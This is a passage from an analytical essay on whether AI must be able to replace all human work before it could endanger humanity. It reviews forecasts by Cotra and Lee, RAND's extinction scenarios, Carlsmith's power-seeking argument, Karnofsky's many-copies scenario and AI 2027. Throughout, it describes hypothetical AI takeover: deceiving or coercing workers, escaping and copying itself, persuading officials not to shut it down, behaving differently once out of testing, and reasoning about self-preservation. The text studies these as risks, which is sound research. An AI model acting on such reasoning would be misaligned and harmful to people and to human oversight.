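Cotra sets a demanding standard by requiring that AI systems be able to go on copying themselves indefinitely without people. They could grow for a while by making their software more efficient, but they would eventually need more hardware. They would have to find new materials as old sources ran out, cope with pollution from their own industry and perhaps protect themselves from geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks all this would require science well beyond what humans know.

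Outliving humanity requires less than self-sufficiency. An AI that could keep one data centre running for 50 years, but could never build another, wouldn't be self-sufficient in Cotra's sense, yet it could still outlast the last human. So even if self-sufficiency is far away, AI might be able to outlast people somewhat sooner. An AI would have reason to wait for self-sufficiency if it had plans for the distant future, but not if it needed only a few decades.

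Self-sufficiency also depends on deployment, since robots must be built before they can do work such as maintaining power stations. Cotra doubts that deployment would lag behind capability by more than a couple of years. She argues that AI companies are already automating their own research as fast as they can, and that chip-making isn't a heavily regulated consumer business. Her forecast depends on this short delay, whereas businesses took decades to adopt electricity.

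In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra offers a way to measure progress: remove all the humans from an industry and see how far output falls. In every major sector the answer is, and always has been, 100%. Farmers have far better machines than they had in the year 1000, but without people the tractors would sit in the fields. She names three thresholds:

- **Adequacy** is the point at which machines on their own can produce anything at all.
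- **Parity** is the point at which removing the AI would slow the sector more than removing the humans would.
- **Supremacy** is the point at which removing the humans would increase output, as it already would for anyone trying to win as many chess games as possible per dollar.

AI could survive without people even if it were merely adequate at producing chips and power. Suppose production of both fell by 95% after everyone died. An employer would regard that fall as proof that humans were irreplaceable. Yet the number of AI systems, though it would shrink as old equipment failed, need not reach zero, provided the remaining systems could still run the remaining factories.

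Cotra expects AI to reach these thresholds in AI research before it reaches them in AI production. She thinks the systems produced by automated research would then learn physical trades from very little data, and the remaining work would mainly be installing AI in enough places and manufacturing enough machinery for it to control. Lee thinks this remaining work will account for most of the time needed.

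### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and in her January post she said it might exist within five. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

Part of the disagreement is about whether robots' bodies, especially their hands, are good enough. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots aren't very useful yet. Cotra leans towards blaming their AI, in which case better AI could make the existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate as well. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the force needed to pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing. Collier brought up the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack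 the sensors to record the signals behind human dexterity, so they can't collect the data to train a robot on them. She had also heard the reply that robot hands might make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than eyes by adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

Lee also worries about the cost and upkeep of robots. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. A human body works for decades in all sorts of conditions and heals its own cuts. Cotra asked whether, if everyone agreed that robots were as good as human bodies and production was doubling every year, it would be right to extrapolate that growth. Lee agreed that manufacturing costs fall predictably once production takes off, but said this wouldn't solve the repair problem.

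Some illustrative arithmetic shows how much each of them has right. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled output annually, they would have made about ten million in total after ten years and more than 100 million after fourteen. That isn't far from Cotra's timeline, if a few million robots are enough. But the total matters only if the robots last. A factory that makes ten million robots a year will eventually keep 200 million in service if each one lasts 20 years, but only about 190,000 if each lasts a week.

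Lee also expects companies to avoid humanoid robots for as long as they can, because a cheap robot bolted to the floor can do 90% of a task if a person sets a box of parts next to it. He thinks companies will automate 95 or 99% of a job and hire someone for the rest. The economy could then become enormously more productive while AI still needed a human at every mine and fab. More broadly, Lee expects delay because, in his experience, technology in the physical world always takes longer than people think. One of his examples is Starship, whose delivery robots he went to see at George Mason University six years before the debate. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. The company has since grown a lot, but that still hasn't happened. He can't say exactly why, though he suspects that repairs, maintenance labour and thin margins all played a part.

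The Starship case is good evidence that useful robots can spread slowly when profits are thin. It is weaker evidence about chip-making, where demand already exceeds supply. Cotra and Collier both think this demand gives companies a strong reason to automate. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC is the bottleneck for AI chips, and efforts to build chip factories in the United States have run into a shortage of trained workers. Lee wasn't sure that labor was limiting production. If a factory ran no faster without workers, automating it would save the owner only their wages.

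Lee also described a thought experiment about tacit knowledge. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and the textbooks, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Better robots wouldn't remove this obstacle, since the people left would already have billions of excellent hands. Cotra replied that companies will have trained AI on what the Taiwanese workers know, because it is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her first reply works only if AI is already in the fabs, learning from the workers, before they are gone. Her second requires AI to be much better at learning the job this way than the people in Lee's example.

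Lee and Cotra both base their forecasts on little data, and both say what would change their minds. Lee would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and how easily people can repair them. Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, and would like someone to map all of AI production and count the tasks humans and robots each do.

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) lists 21 technologies that AI would need to sustain itself, from self-repair and spare parts to energy supply. He concludes that full independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help would speed it up considerably. He drew up the list in conversation with ChatGPT and then asked language models to rate each item's difficulty from one to five. The list is useful, but the ratings are weak evidence about when AI could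 become independent.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

Forecasts about robots matter to the sceptic only if an AI would have to outlast the human workers it depends on in order to kill everyone. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined this in a 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Vermeer (2025), who proposed the project, describes it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether AI could kill every human, with no survivors, and left aside whether it would try.

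Vermeer's team considered nuclear war first. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads in total. Even if an AI launched them all at the places with the most to burn, Vermeer writes, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause human extinction through nuclear war.

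Pathogens worried the team more. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. To leave only 3,000, it would have to kill about 99.99996%. The team still thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could spread it quickly around the world. The main difficulty would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves once they saw what was happening.

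The figure of 800,000 may be more reassuring than it should be. The survivors would be scattered. A city of a million people would have about a hundred of them and no working water supply. The report itself says that such a population would be far more vulnerable to the next disaster, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes it at length. It also says that an attacker could combine methods, for instance by launching nuclear weapons at any population centres left after a pathogen.

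The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Carbon dioxide wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make far more potent greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic produced each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report treats this as a true extinction threat, but finds it unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

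Vermeer concludes that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity, and that without any one of them it would fail:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing for long enough
- the ability to carry on without humans to support it

The last item looks like the necessity claim's missing premise, although being able to carry on is still some way short of being able to do every profession. Vermeer includes it because an attacker would have to hunt down the survivors after society had begun to collapse, which an AI that had shut down couldn't do, and not because the AI would want to save itself. In one scenario from the report, an AI sprays a virus from drones, and as people die, the infrastructure that keeps the AI running "would almost certainly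 shut down".

That could happen well before most people were dead, since workers who are ill or stay at home can't run a power station either. Governments would struggle to keep them at work safely. ALLFED's *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025) warns that stockpiles and factories probably couldn't supply enough protective equipment for vital sectors if someone engineered a highly lethal pathogen to spread widely. A plague would therefore be a poor way for an AI without robots to kill everyone.

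The gas scenario is different because once the gas is in the atmosphere, the planet goes on heating even if nothing is still running in a data centre. If, as Vermeer says, no habitable place remains, the AI has nothing further to do. The Sociable lists the report's minimum requirements for this scenario as the ability to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing, the ability to conceal it and the objective of extinction. The list does not include surviving without human maintainers, which is hard to reconcile with Vermeer's claim that an AI would need all four of his capabilities.

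The chemical plant scenario is also a problem for the sceptic. The plants could have human workers throughout, doing normal jobs for normal wages, and the deaths would begin only after the last shipment. The AI would need to deceive a great many people, including international monitors, and that may well be impossible, but an inability to replace chemical workers wouldn't be what stopped it.

### Whether an AI would mind dying

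An AI that followed the gas plan would destroy itself, so the sceptic has to argue that this would deter it. A standard argument suggests that it often would. Yamakawa, following Bostrom, notes that an AI with almost any long-term goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't pursue the goal once it has stopped running. An AI with the goal of running a company or proving theorems for the next thousand years would defeat that goal by killing the people who kept its chips powered.

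An AI's reason to keep itself running depends on its goal, however. It might have a goal that it could complete, after which its survival would no longer matter to it. If the goal were human extinction, as in RAND's scenarios, the AI's own destruction would be a drawback, but it would still have achieved its goal. People might also give an AI such a goal deliberately. An AI that did want to survive could misjudge whether it still needed human workers, for example by overestimating how long its repair robots would last.

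The deterrent that Richards and colleagues describe protects people only from an AI that understands its dependence on them and acts on it. Two of their own examples count against it, because nothing could have deterred the dangers involved. They use the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which sets off its bombs when certain conditions are met regardless of what happens next, to show that dangerous systems don't have to be intelligent. To show that the more intelligent species doesn't always win, they use the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period, which changed the atmosphere and may have helped to wipe out three-quarters of all species.

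The comparison with oxygen-producing plants is also weak because dependence gives an AI a reason to keep its workers alive, but not to leave them in charge. People depend on plants completely, yet they fence them into fields, breed them to suit human needs and clear the ones they have no use for.

### Keeping the workers alive

Critics of the RAND study make the related point that those who seize power seldom kill everybody. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take its time over what it did next, including causing human extinction. The critics also ask why a superior intelligence would use only the three methods RAND examined, and suggest that an AI could steal money from banks and hire people to do what it couldn't do itself.

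The Dutch example is limited, since Germany also had an army and officials to run the country afterwards. An AI would need people or machines in those roles. But it wouldn't need to replace the electricians, who would still be there, and Dutch power workers didn't have to support the occupation to keep supplying electricity.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. Lee agreed with that rough size, though neither had done a count. That is around 1% of the world's population or less. Even if each of those workers depended on several others for food, housing and medical care, most of humanity would not be needed to keep AI running. AI's dependence on workers therefore protects only the people it needs, and only while it needs them.

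AI could keep that workforce going by paying people, deceiving them or threatening them. A miner in Chile who was paid real wages would have no particular reason to ask who ultimately buys the ore. Lee accepts that an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions through earpieces to people wearing cameras, perhaps a decade or more before robots could do everything humans can, but he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

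Whether the workers would have a choice depends partly on how many of them AI needs. Yamakawa points out that people can bargain with their physical abilities as long as AI can't sustain itself, and might delay its independence to keep that advantage. Tens of millions of workers in dozens of countries would be very hard to watch or bribe, and a strike by even some of them could turn off the power. If AI needed only a few thousand, it could house them all in one town, and Cotra says a small group of people who were coerced or willingly changed sides could be enough.

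Cotra pictures millions of robots doing most of the work, with thousands of people handling the rest. Lee doesn't think thousands would be enough, since the jobs that machines can't do are spread across the world and somebody has to be at each site. He thinks the number could be in the millions, or even tens or hundreds of millions. Nobody has mapped the supply chain in enough detail to know how many people would be needed, and the number will change as companies automate.

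Richards and colleagues consider an AI that manipulates people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend teaching people to recognise manipulation and developing software to combat it, as organisations already do with phishing emails. These measures would help against deception, but they would do little about workers who know they are working for an AI and need the money.

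AI systems could also do great damage without taking over anybody's job or killing the people who support them. RAND has run exercises in which participants advise the US president after a cyberattack. A week later in the game, they learn that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents, which are spreading through the world's digital infrastructure and undermining economies and militaries. The agents in this scenario don't need to maintain their own hardware, because power companies keep it running until somebody decides to shut off the power and accept the loss of other services that depend on it.

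### Independence by another route

The sceptic can drop the claim about takeover and still argue that an AI with the goal of surviving must be able to replace whole professions before it can safely kill everyone. This argument is more defensible, but being able to sustain itself is a different threshold from being able to replace whole professions.

After everyone was dead, AI systems would need to replace only the occupations that keep chips and power stations working, not nurses, chefs or primary school teachers. They would not have to do those jobs the way people do. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still manage most tasks if someone redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs.

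The robots could also be of lower quality. A robot that breaks down every week would fail the AI Impacts survey's test of being better and cheaper than a human worker, and no employer would buy it. But an AI with no human workers left would have no cheaper alternative. Lee says that if it needed only a thousand humanlike bodies, it could get by with such robots, constantly repairing or replacing them.

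AI might not even need robots. Cotra thinks superintelligent systems could direct people and machines in laboratory research until they produced tiny, self-replicating, partly biological devices. In her January post she imagines microscopic machines that copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If that were possible, much of the chain from quartz mine to power grid would become unnecessary, even if no one had built a robot electrician. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might take decades of work on a different kind of technology. He compares it to flight, where engineers can build an airliner but are nowhere near building a bird that lands on a branch. This route is the most speculative part of Cotra's case, and she says only that it is hard to give it a very low probability.

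AI might also pass the sceptic's threshold and still be unable to survive without people. This would happen if it were able to do every human job but people still ran the mines and power stations.

Cotra agrees with the sceptic that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed everyone, or they would be "taking themselves down" as well. But she draws a very different practical conclusion, that developers certainly shouldn't wait for an obviously self-sufficient AI population before putting safeguards in place. In her view, AI could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what it needs, as a misaligned AI does in the scenario *AI 2027*. She also finds it plausible that AI could take over the world and keep firm control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks.

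Anyone who wanted to wait until AI no longer needed human workers would have trouble telling when that point had come. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research and robots are common, but people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody can tell how many of them AI could do without. She suggests watching for signs that an AI model is trying to become less dependent on people, which could appear much earlier. A model that tried to seize power while it still depended on people would presumably try to reduce that dependence.

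## The argument that a few abilities are enough for a takeover

An AI doesn't need to be able to do electrical work if it can pay, deceive or threaten electricians into doing it. Researchers who fear a takeover usually extend this reasoning to most other professions. They think the danger depends on how good AI is at the activities that give people power over one another, such as planning strategy, persuading people and inventing new technology. Nursing and plumbing are essential, but being good at them doesn't give people that kind of power.

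### Carlsmith's threshold

Carlsmith (2021) gives a careful version of this view in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. By his definition, an AI system has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and manipulation, and strategy in business, war and politics. The system can consist of many smaller systems working together, but it should be able to automate the tasks in question almost completely.

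Carlsmith's argument is about systems that also have two other properties. The first is agentic planning, where a system uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The second is strategic awareness, where that model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or keeping power. Such a system could, for example, predict the results of resisting a shutdown roughly as accurately as a person could. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans its moves but lacks strategic awareness because it has no model of anything beyond the board.

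Carlsmith calls systems with all three properties APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). His argument has six steps, and each assumes that the earlier ones are true. By 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive enough to deploy.
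4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of the whole sequence at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He gave the first step about 65%, so his original estimate implies about an 8% chance that the other five would follow. Most of his doubt was therefore about incentives, goals and people's ability to correct mistakes, rather than about whether capable enough systems would exist.

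None of the steps requires AI to replace anybody at work. Carlsmith says he would prefer to define the threshold as something like AI Impacts' high-level machine intelligence, which beats human workers at every task, but he doesn't think AI has to reach that point before the threat arises. His view contradicts the claim that AI must be able to do all human work before it can threaten human survival, although he makes this point in a footnote and doesn't argue for it at length.

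He also acknowledges that he deliberately set a low bar in his definition, so it includes some systems that might not threaten anyone even in large numbers. He has never heard of a good threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts there is one. The general idea behind his argument is that creating agents much more intelligent than people is dangerous, and he grants that this idea might require fuller automation of human thinking than his definition does.

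The abilities on his list span more than a few jobs. An AI that outperformed the best scientists, engineers, generals, hackers and negotiators could already do much of the most demanding desk work. The definition requires only some of these tasks, so an AI might qualify on hacking and persuasion alone, but it is far from obvious that those two would be enough to overpower humanity. For a critic of the necessity claim, an AI with fewer abilities would be a clearer counterexample, but its takeover would be harder to believe.

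The critic's best reply is that a power-seeking AI could look for people to supply the money, equipment or technical knowledge it lacked. It would also work against the people trying to contain it, and Carlsmith contrasts this with a crashed plane or a melted-down nuclear plant, which does terrible harm but doesn't resist the clean-up. Grey and Segerie organise the danger around specific capabilities, including deception, autonomous replication and an AI's awareness of its own situation, none of which is an occupation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that people could lose adequate control of fairly limited systems if they used enough of them or connected them to important decisions.

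### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that AI wouldn't need to be smarter than people to defeat them. The older argument, which he takes from Bostrom, is that a superintelligence could manipulate people, hack into computers around the world, design better AI and invent weapons that no army could resist. Karnofsky finds this plausible but thinks that AI with ordinary human abilities could win through numbers.

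His arithmetic uses estimates from an earlier report by Cotra and relies on an AI system taking far more computation to train than to run. He assumes that the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ computing operations to train, and that one copy of it performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. The developer could therefore use the same amount of computation to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years) or several hundred million copies for about a year each.

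That many copies would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, more than 100 times the number in the US armed forces and reserves, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on each computer.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If each copy took 100 times as much computing power to run, the same resources would support only about three million copies for a year, which would be a formidable organisation but far smaller than the human population. Karnofsky chose figures that assume human-level AI arrives fairly early, around 2036, and says the report's central estimates would give a larger number.

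Karnofsky agrees that switching off the servers would make an uprising harder for the AIs, so they would first need somewhere safe to run. They might recruit people through promises, threats or deception, and have them rent property that would officially belong to humans. Or they might make a company believe that its AIs were doing profitable work when they were working for themselves. He expects some warning signs, but points out that in revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to succeed together. He says his detailed scenarios are speculative.

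Karnofsky assumes that each AI copy can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. His argument is therefore compatible with the view that AI must be able to do all desk work before it can threaten human survival. It does count against the view that AI must first be able to do all work, because the copies have no bodies and depend on human allies or remotely operated machines.

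The argument also counts against any threshold based on how widely AI is deployed. In Karnofsky's second scenario, people are cautious and let human-level AI use only a tiny fraction of the world's computers. Almost nobody has lost a job, but a single AI that escaped could copy itself to other machines, earn money and acquire more machines. Karnofsky thinks this could be more dangerous in many ways than a world full of AI workers, because the escaped AI would have little competition for the remaining computers.

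It is less clear whether huge numbers of copies could make up for missing skills. Three hundred million people cover for each other's weaknesses because they have different strengths, but as many copies of one AI would all share its weaknesses. If the original could not tell when a stranger was lying to it, running more copies wouldn't help much.

### The shortcut through AI research

An AI that lacked the abilities needed for a takeover might still help build a successor that had them. Suppose AI becomes good at AI research before it becomes good at most other things. It helps build a better AI researcher, which helps build a better one still, and the later systems also learn strategy and persuasion. If this took a year or two, AI could become far more capable than any person while people still worked as nurses, plumbers and judges. Anthropic, which is pursuing this kind of automation, accepts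 in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to build its own successors without help might increase the risk of people losing control.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine month by month how this might happen. In late 2025 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, because it wants to beat its competitors in China and the United States. Its new model, Agent-1, is good at many things but especially at AI research, because OpenBrain has trained it for that and has a large codebase for it to learn from, and because code is easy to check. The same training also makes Agent-1 a good hacker.

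By early 2026 in the story, AI helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than it otherwise could. Agent-1 is still bad at simple tasks that take a long time, such as finishing a video game it has never played. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. It would be a poor replacement for most office workers, but it is already speeding up the development of systems that could replace them.

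Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, gives the later dates in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially in 2027, AI passes the human level around the middle of that year, and it is superintelligent by early 2028. AI automates most of the economy only around 2029, so for about a year superintelligent AI exists while most people still have their old jobs. According to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a late-2027 model called Agent-4 makes a year's worth of research breakthroughs every week and threatens to go rogue.

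In the worse of the scenario's two endings, the AI relies on human labour until it no longer needs to. A summary in TBPN Digest (2025) describes how the US government spreads the AI throughout the military and the civil service. The AI, which has goals its makers didn't intend, persuades officials that national security requires them to use it even more widely. It organises the mass production of robots only after officials have become unlikely to shut it down. The summary compares this to the Second World War, when the United States went from making no bombers to making one an hour within three years, and suggests that OpenBrain could begin by buying Ford. Civil servants and factory workers help the AI by doing their jobs until it has enough robots, and then it kills everyone.

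In this story, people lose control before AI has taken over most work, so it is a counterexample to any version of the necessity claim based on deployment. The story is consistent with versions based on capability, because AI passes the human level before its position is secure. A superintelligence that could design a machine for every occupation might meet the AI Impacts test for full automation of labour before any plumber had lost work to it. The sceptic would then be right about the order of events, but nobody could have foreseen the danger from employment figures.

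A scenario can show only that a sequence of events is coherent, not that it is likely. *AI 2027* presents its scenario as a "best guess" and admits that much of it is guesswork. The most important step for this argument comes early, when AI dramatically speeds up research before it can do most other jobs. Some economists think the order would be reversed.

### The case for broad automation first

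Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will take over a large share of ordinary work before it can fully take over research. They expect AI to eventually outperform people at nearly all valuable work, but they think waves of automation will have disrupted labour markets and changed public opinion long before AI transforms science or the economy.

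They estimate that research accounted for only about a fifth of the growth in US output per hour between 1988 and 2022. Output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year, of which privately funded research contributed 0.2 percentage points and public research a similar amount. Investment in equipment and buildings accounted for around half of the growth. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. Anyone who wants to create as much value as possible with AI should therefore use it mainly for work other than research. Companies have a further reason to do this, because much of the benefit of a discovery goes to others.

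Erdil and Barnett also think that research requires many more skills than people assume. They judged that AI could do only six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks through abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others included preparing tissue samples, following safety procedures with toxic materials and directing studies. They then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks in 12 research occupations, and concluded that much of the work requires either physical presence or complex, independent use of a computer. They argue that an AI that could do all of this could also do a great many jobs that are more routine.

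AI research might be an exception, since AI could use it to improve itself. Erdil and Barnett consider a "software-only singularity", in which AIs that do research keep improving their own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. They think this would be about as likely as not if progress depended only on research effort. But AI research also requires experiments, which use a lot of computing power. If more thinking can't easily make up for a shortage of experiments, progress will slow until somebody makes more chips, and AI can speed up chip production only by spreading through the chip industry and its suppliers.

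Economists can measure how easily one input replaces another, but nobody has a good measurement for AI research. The measure is called the elasticity of substitution, and a value below 1 means that a shortage of either input eventually holds back production. One estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If the same number applied to AI research, and researchers and experiments mattered equally at the start, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would speed up research only about fivefold without more computing power. Erdil and Barnett accept that the true number might be 1 or higher, and that they can't rule out a singularity.

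The argument that most of AI's value will come from ordinary work is the least relevant to a takeover. It may be right, but a company could still use a small share of its AI to improve its own models. The company would also keep more of the benefit than most researchers' employers do, at least until its competitors caught up. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes this choice to win a race.

The argument about skills is stronger for medicine than for AI research. An AI researcher has no tissue samples to prepare and does nearly everything on a computer. But the job also includes running a long project, coordinating with colleagues and deciding which experiments are worth doing, and an AI that could do all of that without supervision could probably do many other desk jobs. Experiments are the most serious obstacle, because they could delay even a brilliant AI researcher.

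In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander separates what could slow AI progress, such as a shortage of computing power, from what could slow AI's use in the economy, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. Sceptics often cite both, but scarce computing power would delay superintelligence and give ordinary automation time to catch up, while slow factories and strict regulations would keep people in their jobs as AI went on improving.

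### How strong the feedback is

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) investigated whether AI's contribution to AI research is already large enough to sustain itself. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power for training. Full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

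Their calculation follows a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that finds better algorithms. Each link has a strength, and the acceleration sustains itself if the strengths multiply to more than one:

- **Return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has also roughly tripled. To keep progress at a steady pace, then, research effort has to triple whenever efficiency does.
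- **Effect of efficiency on capability.** Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On their estimate, a tripling of efficiency adds about seven points.
- **Effect of capability on research.** Those seven points would have to triple research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which works out at roughly 15% per point.

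Researchers know least about the third link. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, seven more points would raise research effort by only about 85% instead of tripling it.

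Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe the effect of each extra point is growing, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average suggests. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation a loose first draft and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

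An acceleration might also begin and then fade. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that cost the same, and AI helps with only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would only halve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes a related limit, comparing an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only the low-hanging fruit.

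A shortage of computing power doesn't necessarily mean that AI must replace whole professions before it can threaten human survival, as the sceptic argues. AI companies have to pay for chips, and they do earn money by selling AI that does people's jobs, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors provide most of their budgets. Investors can pay for a great many experiments because of what they expect AI to do later, before it has replaced many workers.

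### One profession instead of all of them

A small part of the necessity claim holds for the route through AI research. AI probably does have to be able to do the work of one occupation, AI researcher, before it becomes dangerous this way, but it doesn't have to be able to do every occupation.

Even for AI researchers, the requirement is that AI can do their work, not that it has taken their jobs. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues while the amount of human labour stays the same, so it could begin with every human researcher still employed. They also point out that regulation or slow adoption might keep people in research after AI could do the work equally well at the same cost. Layoffs of scientists at AI companies could therefore come too late to serve as a warning.

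The versions of the claim that require AI to be able to do all desk work are harder to dismiss. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones are needed to keep the loop going. They think narrow capabilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, and that this would mostly affect tasks whose results are easy to check, such as software and mathematics.

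This supports the critic less than it first appears to. AI research could advance quickly while AI remained unable to do most professions, but political strategy and persuasion are also hard to check. A computer can test millions of programs overnight, but not millions of plans to win over a government. An AI with only narrow capabilities might be a superb programmer and a dangerous hacker, yet lack many of the abilities Carlsmith lists.

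Narrow progress might lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a narrow system that discovers how to learn new things from very little data. The resulting AI could quickly learn persuasion and strategy, but presumably also accountancy and contract law. A counterexample to the "all desk work" version therefore requires a period when AI has learned enough for a takeover but still can't do some desk job, such as running a school or judging a court case. Such a period seems likely, because AI's abilities are so uneven and a takeover requires only some of them. But it might last only a few months, in which case the sceptic's threshold would be only slightly wrong.

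The version that requires AI to be able to do all work, including physical work, is the hardest to defend. Karnofsky's remote workers can't do physical work, and none of the abilities on Carlsmith's list requires manual skill. To defend this version, the sceptic would have to argue that AI with human allies but no robots can't gain lasting control.

### Goals and speed

All of these arguments assume that some AI systems would try to take over, and people disagree about this at least as much as about AI's abilities. Karnofsky sets the question aside by asking readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people keep building AIs that coordinate against them. Carlsmith has to answer it, because his argument fails if capable systems rarely seek power.

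He gives several reasons why APS systems might not matter much. Translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require planning or any awareness of power. Specialised systems might do most of the world's work, as specialised workers do in factories, and developers might avoid APS systems because they are riskier. But many tasks that people want AI to do would benefit from planning and a broad understanding of the world, and training might produce both even if nobody asked for them. If APS systems existed, most objectives would give them a reason to gain power, because power helps with almost anything. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rightly notes that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power or resist people who intervene.

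*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises and adds the precondition that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system that knew this could behave well during tests and differently afterwards, which would make its goals very hard to check.

Doubts about whether AI would seek power don't support the claim that it must be able to replace whole professions before it can threaten human survival. If AI never seeks power, this kind of takeover won't happen, whatever jobs AI can do. To defend the threshold, a sceptic would have to explain why dangerous goals should appear only once AI can do everyone's job. It is easier to imagine them appearing earlier, in any system that makes long-term plans.

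Some of these arguments depend on speed more than others. Carlsmith says he relies less than other writers do on a very rapid increase in AI's abilities, or on a single actor coming to dominate the world. The route through AI research requires speed. If each generation of AI took several years to produce the next, businesses would have time to put each one to work, and many professions might disappear before any system could take over.

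Forecasts of that speed vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an August 2025 study in which forecasters estimated the chance that the growth rate of effective compute, a measure of both computing power and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, while superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is about a different event, and such an AI might build its successor slowly. Local opposition could also slow everyone down. It led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

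## The argument that people could cause the catastrophe with AI's help

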